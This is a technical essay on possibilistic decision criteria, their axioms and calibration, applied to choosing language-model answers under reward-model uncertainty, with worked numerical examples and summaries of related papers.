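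This behaviour corresponds to an axiom called restricted conjunctive dominance. If gamble g beats gamble f, and a sure reward y also beats f, then g capped at y must still beat f. Expected utility violates this axiom, as a numerical example from Dubois and colleagues shows. With probability 0.93, g pays 1,000 and f pays 3. Otherwise, g pays 2 and f pays 100. The expected values are 930.14 for g and 9.79 for f, so both g and a sure payment of 10 beat f. Capping g at 10 reduces its expected value to 9.44, which is less than f's.

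A designer might find the axiom attractive, because a cap on the reward could then overturn a comparison only if the cap was no better than the losing option. The 99% fall in g's value could justify ranking it lower only if a reward of 1,000 is a hundred times as good as a reward of 10. A ranking of outcomes doesn't contain that information, and a learned score may not either.

### The safe default

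Answer C, the stock reply, had a known reward of 0.4. Under the pessimistic criterion, a known reward c beats another action exactly when that action has some outcome with satisfaction below c and possibility above 1 − c. C therefore beats any alternative that has an outcome worse than 0.4 with possibility above 0.6. B's bad reward has a possibility of exactly 0.6, so B and C tied. If that possibility rose to 0.8, C would win.

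The condition becomes easier to meet as the default gets better. A default worth 0.9 beats any action whose reward has a possibility above 0.1 of falling below 0.9. A default worth 0.1 beats only actions whose rewards could very plausibly be below 0.1. If the developer knows nothing about the alternatives, each has value 0, so any default with a reward above 0 beats them.

For a language model, the default might be a refusal or a request for clarification. A pessimistic system that gives refusals a fairly high reward would refuse too often. The developer can correct this by rating refusals accurately. If refusing a harmless request is nearly useless, its reward should be low, and then only grave and highly plausible failings will make the system refuse. The criterion doesn't specify how to set that reward, although the system's behaviour depends heavily on it.

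### Selecting overrated answers

These properties lead to predictions about reward optimisation that no experiment seems to have tested. Suppose two answers both have a true reward of 0.7. The developer describes answer P with the triangular range (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) and answer Q with (0.5, 0.75, 1). The developer slightly overrates Q and is less sure about it than about P.

For a symmetric triangular range with most plausible reward b and half-width w, the earlier formulas become U_pes = b/(1 + w) and U_opt = (b + w)/(1 + w).

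| Answer | Most plausible reward | Half-width | U_pes | U_opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.636 | 0.727 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

A system that used the most plausible rewards would choose Q, with a lead of 0.05. The optimistic criterion also chooses Q and increases its lead to 0.073, because a wider range raises the optimistic value of any answer that isn't already ideal. A search through many answers would therefore favour ones that are overrated or merely unfamiliar. The pessimistic criterion chooses P, but it would switch to Q if the developer became confident enough about Q to narrow its half-width to less than about 0.18.

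That switch would be a mistake if the extra confidence were unjustified. If every answer has the same half-width, both criteria rank the answers by b alone, so the pessimistic criterion selects the same overrated answer as a system with no caution. Pessimism helps only if the developer's ranges are wider for the answers that the reward model overrates. The ranges would be wider in the three-action example of Banerjee and colleagues, because the worst action also had the least reliable estimate, but not if several reward models agreed on the same mistaken estimate.

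### Optimism as a way to explore

Optimism can be useful in reinforcement learning because a system that always chooses the action with the highest estimated reward may never discover a better one. Many algorithms therefore add a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions, a strategy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

The optimistic criterion would have a similar effect on answers A and B. The optimist tries B first. If B's true reward is 0.2, its range shrinks to that single value and the optimist moves on to A. If the reward is 1, the optimist has found an excellent answer. The pessimist chooses A every time and never learns B's true reward. The optimist's mistakes are temporary here because each choice reveals the true reward.

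Training against a fixed reward model lacks this correction. When the system chooses an overrated answer, it receives the same inflated score again, and the mistake can't be detected from the score. A developer could reasonably use optimism to decide which answers to send to human annotators, whose judgements would correct the ranges, and pessimism to decide which answers to show users.

Optimism can also waste effort when exploring. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, point out that adding a bonus to an unreliable estimate can mislead the system, because even small errors in the reward can spread to its estimates of long-term value and cause unnecessary exploration. They replace the sum with a weighted average:

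guided reward = (1 − p) · estimated reward + p · uncertainty.

The weight p is the current uncertainty about the action divided by its maximum. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and both have uncertainty 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Adding the uncertainty as a bonus gives scores of 1.7 and 1.1, which leaves the unreliable gap of 0.6 unchanged. The guided rewards are 0.82 and 0.70, which reduces the gap to 0.12. The gap will widen again as evidence accumulates.

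Ma and Lee proved that their method's regret, its total shortfall compared with the best policy, is close to the lowest that any method can guarantee over a long run. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the method uses numerical measures of uncertainty throughout. The optimistic possibilistic criterion has no comparable guarantee.

### Axioms for ranking lotteries

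An axiomatic theory consists of conditions on a chooser's preferences and a proof that only one kind of formula satisfies them. A designer can then judge the conditions instead of the formula.

Dubois and Prade stated their axioms for lotteries whose outcomes have degrees of possibility. A compound lottery (λ/π₁, μ/π₂) leads to lottery π₁ with possibility λ and to π₂ with possibility μ, where the larger of λ and μ is 1. It gives outcome x the possibility

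max(min(λ, π₁(x)), min(μ, π₂(x))).

Their 1995 system had six axioms, which Zapico restates:

1. The chooser can rank all lotteries, and the ranking is transitive.
2. A plain set of fully possible outcomes is exactly as good as some single outcome in the set.
3. If one lottery makes every outcome at least as possible as another lottery does, it is no better than the other. This is uncertainty aversion.
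4. Replacing part of a compound lottery with something equally good does not change its value. This is independence.
5. A compound lottery is as good as the simple lottery that the formula above produces.
6. If π′ is no better than π, mixing some degree of total ignorance into π makes the two equally good. This is continuity.

The second axiom departs most clearly from expected utility, under which a fair gamble between 0 and 1 is worth 0.5 even if no outcome has that value. Zapico defends the axiom for one-off decisions, where the chooser will receive one of the outcomes, not their average. The axiom is harder to defend in this way for repeated decisions.

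Zapico also found that some axioms of the 1995 theorem were redundant and that the pessimistic criterion itself could violate continuity. If an outcome's satisfaction level matches no degree on the possibility scale, no mixture of the best outcome with ignorance is exactly as good as that outcome. The repaired theory requires each satisfaction level to have a counterpart on the possibility scale.

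In *Lexicographic Combinations of Preference Relations in the Context of Possibilistic Decision Theory*, Godo and Zapico state the repaired system with only four axioms. Ranking, uncertainty aversion and independence remain. The new continuity axiom requires every lottery to be as good as some lottery in which the best outcome is fully possible and the worst has possibility λ. Any preference that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by U_pes for some choice of satisfaction degrees.

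Answer B shows how these axioms produce the number 0.4. With the scale used so far, a known reward r is as good as a lottery in which the ideal reward is fully possible and the worst has possibility 1 − r. Independence allows the chooser to replace each of B's rewards with its equivalent lottery:

- The reward of 1 contributes nothing to the possibility of the worst outcome.
- The reward of 0.8 has possibility 1, so it contributes min(1, 0.2) = 0.2.
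- The reward of 0.2 has possibility 0.6, so it contributes min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6.
- The reward of 0 has possibility 0.2, so it contributes min(0.2, 1) = 0.2.

The largest contribution is 0.6, so B is as good as a lottery in which the ideal reward has possibility 1 and the worst has possibility 0.6. Reversing the scale gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The optimistic criterion reverses the third axiom, so that more possible outcomes make a lottery at least as good. The continuity axiom changes to match, and now requires every lottery to be as good as one in which the worst outcome is fully possible and the best has possibility λ.

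Independence is appealing because without it, the value of an answer could depend on the larger gamble that contained it, and a developer could not evaluate answers one at a time. Uncertainty aversion is more controversial. Giang and Shenoy criticise it with a choice between the worst prize for certain and a gamble that could give either the best prize or the worst, where both outcomes are fully possible. The pessimistic criterion values both options at 0, even though the gamble could give the best prize. The optimistic criterion makes the corresponding mistake at the top of the scale, valuing the same gamble as highly as a guaranteed best prize.

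For reward optimisation, the optimistic tie seems more dangerous. A system that ranks an answer known to be ideal equally with one whose reward is completely unknown could easily choose the unknown one. The pessimistic tie arises only when every available option has the lowest possible pessimistic value, and the optimistic value can then break it in favour of an option that might turn out well, as Godo and Zapico note.

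Giang and Shenoy also complain that the axiom treats information as valuable in itself. They ask how a person should decide whether to be an "optimist" or a "pessimist", and argue that attitudes to uncertainty belong in an individual's utilities, not in the theory. The complaint about information is weaker than it looks, because a longer list of possible outcomes can only look worse to a chooser who counts only ways to fail, whatever value information has. The question about attitude is also less awkward for a designer than for a person, since the designer is choosing how a system should behave and doesn't need to discover an existing temperament.

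### Axioms for ranking acts

The lottery axioms assume that the chooser already has a possibility distribution. In probability theory, the statistician Leonard Savage had shown how to avoid such an assumption. He derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the chooser's ranking of acts, which assign an outcome to each state. In reward optimisation, each answer is an act because it has a reward under every candidate reward function.

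Dubois and colleagues adapted this approach to finite ordinal scales. They proved that a chooser's preferences follow a Sugeno integral if they satisfy five conditions. The chooser must rank all acts consistently and prefer at least one outcome to another. Replacing a fixed outcome with a better one in some states must never make an act worse, though it need not make it better. The fourth condition is restricted conjunctive dominance, the axiom about caps. The fifth is restricted disjunctive dominance, which is about floors. If f beats both g and a sure reward y, it must also beat the act that gives the better of g and y in each state.

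Expected value violates the condition about floors too. Suppose g gives a reward of 1 under one reward function and 0 under another, with equal probabilities. Its expected value is 0.5, so a sure 0.6 beats both g and a sure 0.4. With a floor of 0.4, g has an expected value of 0.7 and beats the sure 0.6. The pessimistic criterion gives g with this floor a value of 0.4, so the floor raises g's value to the level of the floor and no higher.

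Strengthening one of the two dominance conditions picks out one of the two possibilistic criteria:

- **Conjunctive dominance** gives the pessimistic criterion. If g and h both beat f, then so does the act that pays the worse of g and h in every state.
- **Disjunctive dominance** gives the optimistic criterion. If f beats both g and h, then it also beats the act that pays the better of g and h in every state.

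Each axiom has an equivalent form that is easier to recognise in behaviour. Under the pessimism axiom, if improving an act's outcomes in one set of states makes the act strictly better, then no change confined to a separate set can make it strictly better. For example, suppose an answer has reward 0.2 under one fully possible reward function and 0.6 under another. Raising the 0.2 to 0.8 increases its pessimistic value from 0.2 to 0.6, but raising the 0.6 to 0.8 leaves the value at 0.2. Under the optimism axiom, if worsening an act's outcomes in one set of states makes the act strictly worse, then no change confined to a separate set can make it strictly worse.

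*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* presents such an axiom system as an operationally testable description of possibility theory. A tester could offer a system two improvements to the same answer, each under a different group of reward functions. If the system valued each improvement on its own, it would not be pessimistic in the sense of the theorem, even if its designers had intended it to be.

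Conjunctive dominance looks too strict when different answers succeed under different reward functions. Suppose act g has rewards 1 and 0 under two fully possible functions, h has 0 and 1, and f has 0.3 under both. Someone who thinks the two functions are equally probable would value g and h at 0.5 each and prefer both to f. But the act that gives the worse of g's and h's rewards under each function always gives 0, which is less than f, so these preferences violate the axiom. The pessimist satisfies the axiom by rejecting both g and h in favour of f, which seems wasteful.

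But a policy can hedge by giving g half the time and h the other half. Its expected reward is then 0.5 under either reward function, so its pessimistic value is 0.5 and it beats f. Always giving g would not average out over many prompts, because the same reward function is correct for every prompt. This defence needs rewards that the developer can meaningfully average, so it fails on a purely ordinal scale.

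More oddly, disjunctive dominance implies that an optimist places no value on learning the correct reward function before answering. A system that learned it could get the better outcome of g and h in every state. The optimist values this informed choice at only the larger of U_opt(g) and U_opt(h), whereas the pessimist values g and h at 0 but the informed choice at 1. An optimist still gathers information as a side effect of trying uncertain actions, but it sees no point in asking a question first. A designer who wants a system to ask for clarification would have a good reason to reject the axiom.

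Dubois and Fargier surveyed axiom systems of this type in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* and found that ordinal settings lead to possibility theory rather than probability theory. They also concluded that the resulting rules are often indecisive, too adventurous or too coarse.

### The sure-thing principle

This list does not include Savage's most famous axiom, the sure-thing principle, which requires a preference between two acts to depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. So if two answers have the same reward under some reward function, that shared reward should not affect which answer the system prefers.

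Both possibilistic criteria violate it. Suppose reward functions R₁ and R₂ are both fully possible. One answer has reward 0.8 under R₁ and another has 0.4, and they have the same reward under R₂.

| Shared reward under R₂ | U_pes of the two answers | U_opt of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

The pessimist strictly prefers the answer with 0.8 when the shared reward is 1 but is indifferent when it is 0.2, even though the comparison under R₁ is the same. The optimist is indifferent when the shared reward is 1 and strictly prefers the answer with 0.8 when it is 0.2.

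A possibilistic theory can satisfy the sure-thing principle only in the trivial case of a single possible state. Savage's axioms, which include the principle, require the chooser's ranking of events to be additive, as probability is. Possibility is maxitive instead, so if s₁ is fully possible, the event "s₁ or s₂" is no more possible than s₁ alone, even when s₂ could also happen.

The principle would be useful to a designer because it would let a system compare two answers by examining only the reward functions that score them differently. Without it, training could also lack a signal. If one fully possible reward function gives every answer to a prompt a score of 0.2, and no plausible function gives any of them less, all the answers have a pessimistic value of 0.2. That value then gives the system no basis for preferring a good answer to a mediocre one. Such ties can also occur when one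 answer is at least as good as another under every reward function and better under some.

Defenders of non-additive theories often cite an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Cautious people apparently violate it on purpose, so it may be a poor standard of rationality.

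This defence does not cover the possibilistic criteria, because Ellsberg's example involves a strict reversal of preference, which neither criterion can produce. Zapico lists a weak sure-thing principle that allows a change in the shared outcomes to turn a strict preference into a tie but not to reverse it. The pessimistic criterion satisfies this principle because it takes the minimum of two parts, one that differs between the options and one that they share. If the shared part is low enough, the options tie, but their order cannot reverse. Other Sugeno integrals can reproduce the preferences that people show in Ellsberg's example, as can the lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value across a family of probability distributions.

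The better defence is that a tie does limited harm. A system that obeys the weak principle will never strictly prefer the answer with 0.4 to the answer with 0.8, whatever the shared reward. It may rank the two equally, but a secondary rule can then select the answer with 0.8.

### One scale for both attitudes

Giang and Shenoy proposed a single theory that includes both criteria as special cases. They started with the standard lottery, which can give only the best prize or the worst. They wrote its value as a pair ⟨λ, μ⟩, where λ is the possibility of the best prize, μ is the possibility of the worst, and at least one is 1.

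These pairs have a natural order, from ⟨0, 1⟩, the worst prize for certain, to ⟨1, 0⟩, the best prize for certain. They rise from ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨1, 1⟩, where both prizes are fully possible, as the best prize becomes more possible. They then rise to ⟨1, 0⟩ as the worst prize becomes less possible. The gamble ⟨1, 1⟩ now ranks strictly between the worst and best prizes, so both of the criticised ties disappear.

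Their system keeps the ranking and independence axioms but replaces uncertainty aversion and its optimistic opposite with this order on standard lotteries. Its continuity axiom requires only that every known outcome be as good as some standard lottery. To value a general lottery, the chooser caps both numbers in each outcome's pair at that outcome's possibility, then takes the largest first number and the largest second number across all outcomes.

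A chooser with an intermediate attitude might assign these pairs to the six rewards in the example:

| Reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | ⟨0, 1⟩ | ⟨0.4, 1⟩ | ⟨0.8, 1⟩ | ⟨1, 0.8⟩ | ⟨1, 0.4⟩ | ⟨1, 0⟩ |

Answer B has value ⟨1, 0.6⟩, answer A has ⟨1, 0.8⟩ and answer C has ⟨0.8, 1⟩, so the ranking is B, A, C. The pessimistic criterion ranks A first instead. This ranking separates A from C, as the optimistic criterion does. If the possibility that B's reward is 0.2 rose from 0.6 to 0.8, B would tie with A. If it rose to 1, B would fall behind A but remain ahead of C.

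The chooser's attitude now depends only on which known reward they consider as good as a gamble in which the best and worst prizes are both fully possible. For a pessimist this is the worst reward, which puts all the pairs in the upper half of the scale, and for an optimist it is the best reward, which puts them all in the lower half. In the table, the equivalent reward falls between 0.4 and 0.6. An older rule, which Zapico attributes to Hurwicz, also moves between the extremes by taking a weighted average of an action's best and worst outcomes. That rule needs numerical satisfactions, whereas the pairs need only an order.

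Giang and Shenoy first developed the idea for a different measure of uncertainty, in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2000). Each prize has a whole-number degree of disbelief, which is 0 if the chooser does not disbelieve that the prize will come. The value of a standard lottery is the disbelief in the worst prize minus the disbelief in the best. This difference measures how firmly the chooser believes that the best prize will come, which explains the order on the pairs.

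The pairs still leave some ties. For example, an answer whose reward could be 0 or 0.6 and one whose reward could be 0 or 1 both have value ⟨1, 1⟩ if each of these rewards is fully possible. The theory is also less new than it first appeared. Godo and Zapico proved that pairing the pessimistic and optimistic values can reproduce its ranking if the two criteria use different but linked satisfaction degrees, although Giang and Shenoy had suspected that no such pairing could. The chooser compares two lotteries by their optimistic values and uses the pessimistic values only to break ties. Comparing them in the opposite order gives the same ranking.

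In the example, the optimistic part treats every reward of 0.6 or more as ideal, and the pessimistic part treats every reward of 0.4 or less as worthless. A and B tie with an optimistic value of 1, so they are ranked by pessimistic value, and B comes first with 0.4 to A's 0.2. C comes last because its optimistic value is only 0.8.

Like the two older systems, this one needs a developer who can match rewards with degrees of uncertainty. *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (Weng, 2005) traces this requirement to the continuity axiom, which compares sure outcomes with uncertain lotteries. To use any of the three systems, the developer must be able to say how possible it has to be that an otherwise ideal answer is worthless before that answer is no better than one known to be mediocre.

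## Where the degrees of possibility and the common scale come from

In the examples so far, the developer already had a degree of possibility for every reward and a scale for comparing those degrees with satisfaction. In practice, the developer has to obtain both. The degrees can come from human judgements, confidence intervals or the fit to the training data, but the resulting numbers don't all mean the same thing. The common scale is harder to justify, and a seemingly harmless change of scale can reverse the choice between two answers.

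### Graded judgements as fuzzy numbers

Annotators give graded judgements such as "slightly better", though they don't normally describe fuzzy ranges. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts these judgements into triangular fuzzy numbers of the same form (a, b, c) as the triangular ranges above. The scale measures how strongly an annotator prefers answer A to answer B.

| Judgement | Triangular fuzzy number |
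|---|---|
| B is clearly better | (0, 0.1, 0.2) |
| B is slightly better | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Tie | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) |
| A is slightly better | (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) |
| A is clearly better | (0.8, 0.9, 1) |

The method then has four steps:

1. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, it combines the annotators' triangles in a weighted average that limits the influence of outliers.
2. It averages across criteria, giving more weight to those on which the annotators agree.
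3. It replaces the final triangle with the mean of its three numbers, μ.
4. It trains the language model by a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. If μ = 0.7, the training treats the comparison as 70% in favour of A and 30% in favour of B.

Pan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On 200 pairs from the MultiPref dataset where annotators agreed, the trained model preferred the right answer 90% of the time, against 79.5% for ordinary DPO and 89.5% for SimPO, the most accurate rival. On 200 pairs where annotators disagreed, the ideal probability is near 50%. The new method was off by 8 percentage points on average, DPO by 10 and SimPO by 40. Its advantage over SimPO was mostly in avoiding overconfidence.

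It is less clear that the fuzzy numbers improved accuracy. When Pan and colleagues replaced each triangle with its middle value, accuracy on the agreed pairs fell from 90% to 85.5%, a difference of nine pairs. But all five triangles are symmetric and equally wide, so their weighted averages are also symmetric, and μ always equals the middle value of the final triangle. By the published formulas, the two versions should have produced the same training targets. The difference probably comes from an implementation detail or chance variation between training runs.

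The fixed width would also be a problem for the possibilistic criteria, because they rank equally wide symmetric ranges by their middle values alone. One annotator's hasty "slightly better" produces the same triangle as fifty careful judgments of "slightly better", so a developer who wants caution needs widths that depend on the evidence.

### Stacked confidence intervals

Statistical estimates can provide such widths. Suppose a developer has several nested intervals for a reward, each with a confidence level. A value outside a 90% confidence interval can have a possibility of at most 0.1. Each value gets the lowest limit that applies to it, and a value inside every interval gets degree 1.

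For a normally distributed estimate with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, three intervals give this distribution:

| Rewards | Possibility |
|---|---|
| 0.633 to 0.767 (the 50% interval) | 1 |
| The rest of 0.536 to 0.864 (the 90% interval) | 0.5 |
| The rest of 0.442 to 0.958 (the 99% interval) | 0.1 |
| All others | 0.01 |

The pessimistic value is 0.536. Rewards just above 0.536 have a floor of only 0.5, so they keep their own value, while lower rewards have a floor of at least 0.9. If the developer used every confidence level instead of three, the pessimistic value would rise to 0.613, because using only three rounds most degrees of possibility up.

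In the complete stack, the degree of possibility of a reward r is the probability of drawing a value whose density is no higher than the density at r. Martin and colleagues call this formula the probability-to-possibility transform. For a bell curve, the degree equals the two-sided p-value of r.

Martin and colleagues also build possibility distributions directly from data and prove that these are calibrated, meaning that whatever the true value is, it receives a degree of α or less with probability at most α. The level cut at 0.1 is therefore a 90% confidence set, even in small samples. They contrast this with the false confidence theorem (2019), which shows that no probability distribution built from data can be calibrated for every hypothesis. Their guarantee requires a correct statistical model, which for a reward model would mean that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry–Luce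 formula.

The possibilistic criterion adds little unless the developer has two or more intervals. With one 90% interval, rewards inside it have degree 1 and all others have degree 0.1, which gives those others a floor of 0.9. The pessimistic value is then the interval's lower end, or 0.9 if that end is higher. If the developer treats the interval as certain, rewards outside it have degree 0 and the value is always the lower end. Conservative training methods already use such lower confidence bounds.

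### Degrees from the training loss

Training a reward model already produces a number that can rank candidate reward functions, namely the loss. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, give the best-fitting setting of a neural network degree 1 and every other setting the degree

exp(−[its total loss − the lowest total loss]).

With the standard loss for classification, this is the relative likelihood, a long-established statistical measure. Reward models use the same type of loss, so the formula could supply π(R) directly. The three candidate functions in the first example had degrees 1, 0.7 and 0.4, which would correspond to excess losses of 0, 0.36 and 0.92. These losses are small, since if the best function gave an annotator's choice a probability of 73% and another function gave it 50%, that single comparison would reduce the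 second function's degree to 0.68.

Large datasets therefore rule out almost every function that fits noticeably worse. An average excess of 0.001 per comparison adds up to 62 over 62,000 comparisons, which makes the degree of possibility practically zero. But two functions that agree on the training data and differ only on unfamiliar answers have the same degree. So the fuzzy range should be narrow for familiar answers and wide for unfamiliar ones, which is what a cautious system needs.

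Calculating that range exactly is impractical. For each possible prediction, the developer would have to find the best-fitting network that makes it. Ni and colleagues avoid the search by assuming that a large network can change its prediction on one example without affecting the others, so that only that example's own label matters. They then train a network to output a Dirichlet possibility function, a simple shape with one number of "evidence" per class. For a choice between two answers with evidence a and b, the degree of the claim "people prefer the first with probability p" would be

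π(p) = (p/m)^a · ((1 − p)/(1 − m))^b, where m = a/(a + b).

Evidence of 3 and 1 puts the peak at 75% and gives an even split a possibility of 0.59. Increasing the evidence to 30 and 10 keeps the peak at 75% but lowers the possibility of an even split to 0.005.

Ni and colleagues tested the method mainly on images. A network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset had to identify photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. It scored 91.7 out of 100, slightly above the best rival single network at 91.2. With the hundred-class version, it scored 73.3, below the same rival's 75.4.

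The method's main assumption can fail when identical examples have conflicting labels, which would be a problem for preference data. Ni and colleagues call such conflicts rare, which is true for images, but Pan and colleagues report disagreement on 39% of the examples in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the labels for the same pair solves the problem. Two opposite votes then give the degree 4p(1 − p), which correctly peaks at an even split.

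### Two readings of the same number

Unlike a plain ranking, confidence intervals support the upper-probability reading, in which each degree of possibility is an upper bound on a probability. If "the reward is below 0.3" has possibility 0.1, its probability is at most 10%. A developer can check this by looking at many answers for which that statement has possibility 0.1. No more than about a tenth of them should have a reward below 0.3.

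On this reading, a pessimistic value of 0.6 means that the reward is at least 0.6 with a probability of at least 60%, under every probability distribution within the bounds. Rounding a degree up is safe because it admits more distributions and can only lower the pessimistic value, whereas rounding down could exclude the correct distribution.

Under the ordinal reading, only the order of the degrees has meaning. The survey *Qualitative possibility theory and its applications to constraint satisfaction* (1999) defines "qualitative" this way. On this reading, no observed frequency could show that a degree of 0.1 is wrong.

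The distinction matters for degrees from the training loss, because a relative likelihood ranks reward functions but is not yet calibrated in Martin and colleagues' sense. For one unknown quantity and a large sample, a standard approximation converts a relative likelihood of 0.6 into a calibrated degree of 0.31, and 0.15 into 0.05. The order stays the same, but the pessimistic criterion would treat the two sets of numbers differently.

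### How good current reward intervals are

*RewardUQ* (2026) is a systematic comparison of reward models that output an upper and a lower bound as well as a score. The bounds are the score plus or minus a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. Its authors compared four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one language model;
- an ensemble of 8 lightly modified copies of the language model;
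- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the score varies;
- a Bayesian linear layer, which estimates the uncertainty of its own weights.

They trained these on three preference datasets, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known preferences.

In the tests, a prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. If the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6, they overlap, so the prediction that the first answer is better is not confident, even though the first answer's middle score is one point higher. The gap between the two scores could be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2, so the probability that people prefer the first answer is between 45% and 90%.

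The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings but did worse than the first ensemble on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Models already tuned for scoring answers did better than general-purpose ones, particularly with the two methods that leave the language model unchanged. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

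The bounds looked well calibrated on average. The error, measured as how far the observed preference rates fell outside the predicted bounds, was typically below 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it rose sharply for the first ensemble when it was built on the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

A low error of this kind is weaker evidence than it appears. Bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly because they can never be wrong, so *RewardUQ* also has a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The error is an average over groups of comparisons, so it could hide individual answers whose intervals are badly wrong. A search for high scores would favour those answers, and *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. It also uses only one multiple of the uncertainty per method. A developer who wanted a stack of intervals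 could vary that multiple, but would then need to measure the confidence of each interval separately.

### A change of scale that reverses the choice

Even if the degrees were perfectly calibrated, the developer would still have to decide how to compare them with rewards. If the developer squares every reward in the example of answers A and B, the best reward is still 1, the worst is still 0, and the rewards keep the same ranking.

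| Answer | U_pes with the original rewards | U_pes with the squared rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.40 |

A's value is its most plausible reward, which falls from 0.6 to 0.36. B's value comes from the floor under its bad reward. That floor depends only on possibility, so it stays at 0.4. The pessimist therefore now chooses B. Recalibrating the possibilities can have the same effect. If B's degrees were relative likelihoods, the approximation above would raise the floor from 0.4 to 0.69, and the pessimist would choose B with the original rewards.

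Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give a similar example with two states, of possibility 1 and 0.5. The first act has the best of four outcomes in the likelier state and the worst in the other. The second act has the second-best outcome in the likelier state and the third-best in the other. If the four outcomes have satisfactions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the criterion prefers the first act by 0.4 to 0.3. If they have 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it prefers the second by 0.7 to 0.6. The outcomes and the states are ranked the same way in both cases, so the preference changes because the satisfactions have moved relative to the degrees of possibility.

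That position determines how cautious the criterion is. If all the satisfactions are low enough, they lie below the floor of every outcome that is less than fully possible, so only the fully possible outcomes count. If they are all high enough, no floor has any effect, and the criterion becomes Wald's maximin rule over every outcome that isn't excluded.

The same thing happens within a single scale. Here are three answers with normally distributed estimates and equal standard deviations of 0.1, using every confidence level:

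| Mean reward | U_pes | Reduction from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.266 | 0.034 |
| 0.7 | 0.613 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 0.778 | 0.122 |

Each pessimistic value is the lower end of the confidence interval whose level equals that value. The criterion therefore uses the 78% interval for the best answer and the 27% interval for the worst, although the developer is equally uncertain about both. This extra caution about high scores follows from the choice of scale, and the developer may not have intended it. A designer might still want it, since overrated answers tend to be among the high scores.

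### Scores without a zero, and grades with one

This choice is more arbitrary for most reward models, because their scores have no natural top, bottom or zero. *RewardUQ* points out that the members of an ensemble can therefore drift to different overall levels without changing the training loss, which inflates the apparent uncertainty. It adds a penalty that pulls scores towards zero to counter this.

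The criteria need satisfactions between 0 and 1. A natural choice is the probability that an answer beats some reference answer. Suppose answer D has a known score of 1, and answer E has a score of 3 with possibility 1 and −2 with possibility 0.6.

| Score of the reference answer | U_pes of D | U_pes of E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The pessimist chooses the safe answer D when the reference is weak and the risky answer E when it is strong. Changing the reference only subtracts a constant from every score, and the developer could not determine the right constant from pairwise comparisons, however many they collected.

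Grades are a partial remedy. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. Its basic training raises the probability that the preferred answer gets the higher grade. An additional stage uses absolute quality labels to push bad answers towards grades 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. The 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error on these three quality levels was 26.7% before training, 10.6% after basic training and 5.2% after the additional stage.

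These grades have a top and a bottom, and a "good" answer to one prompt should be comparable with a "good" answer to another. The probabilities are easy to convert into degrees of possibility. Suppose grades 7, 8, 6, 3 and 2 have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The degree of each grade is the total probability of all grades no more probable than it, including itself, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If satisfaction rises evenly from 0 at grade 1 to 1 at grade 9, the pessimistic value is 0.70 and the average satisfaction is 0.675, so the pessimistic criterion is less cautious here than a plain average.

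However, the grades alone don't justify assuming even spacing. The paper's score also relies on this assumption, because it uses the nine probabilities to average the grades as numbers. Using only the most probable grade respects the ordinal scale, but in the paper's tests performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because so many answers tied. More importantly, the grades don't measure possibility. A developer must still decide whether an answer known to be a 6 is better than one that is probably a 9 but might be a 1.

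### Setting the scale or avoiding it

In Giang and Shenoy's statement of the pessimistic criterion, a function h converts each degree of possibility into a level of satisfaction, so the two scales need not use the same numbers. The developer can find this link directly by matching each level of satisfaction with an equally good gamble in which the ideal reward is fully possible and the worst is possible to some degree, as the continuity axiom requires.

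In the example, B is as good as a gamble whose worst reward has possibility 0.6. A developer should choose A if they would rather have A's most plausible reward for certain than take that gamble, and B if they would rather gamble. The developer has to answer only this one question to make the decision, but seven to set a full scale of nine grades, because the top and bottom grades are fixed.

The drawback is that these answers express an attitude to risk, which can't be found in a preference dataset or confirmed by experiment, and two sensible developers might disagree about it. The questions are also strange, particularly if degrees of possibility are only ordinal. Giang and Shenoy find it counterintuitive that even the worst prize must be equivalent to some gamble in which the best prize is fully possible. The upper-probability reading helps a little, since "possible to degree 0.6" then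 means "with a chance of up to 60%".

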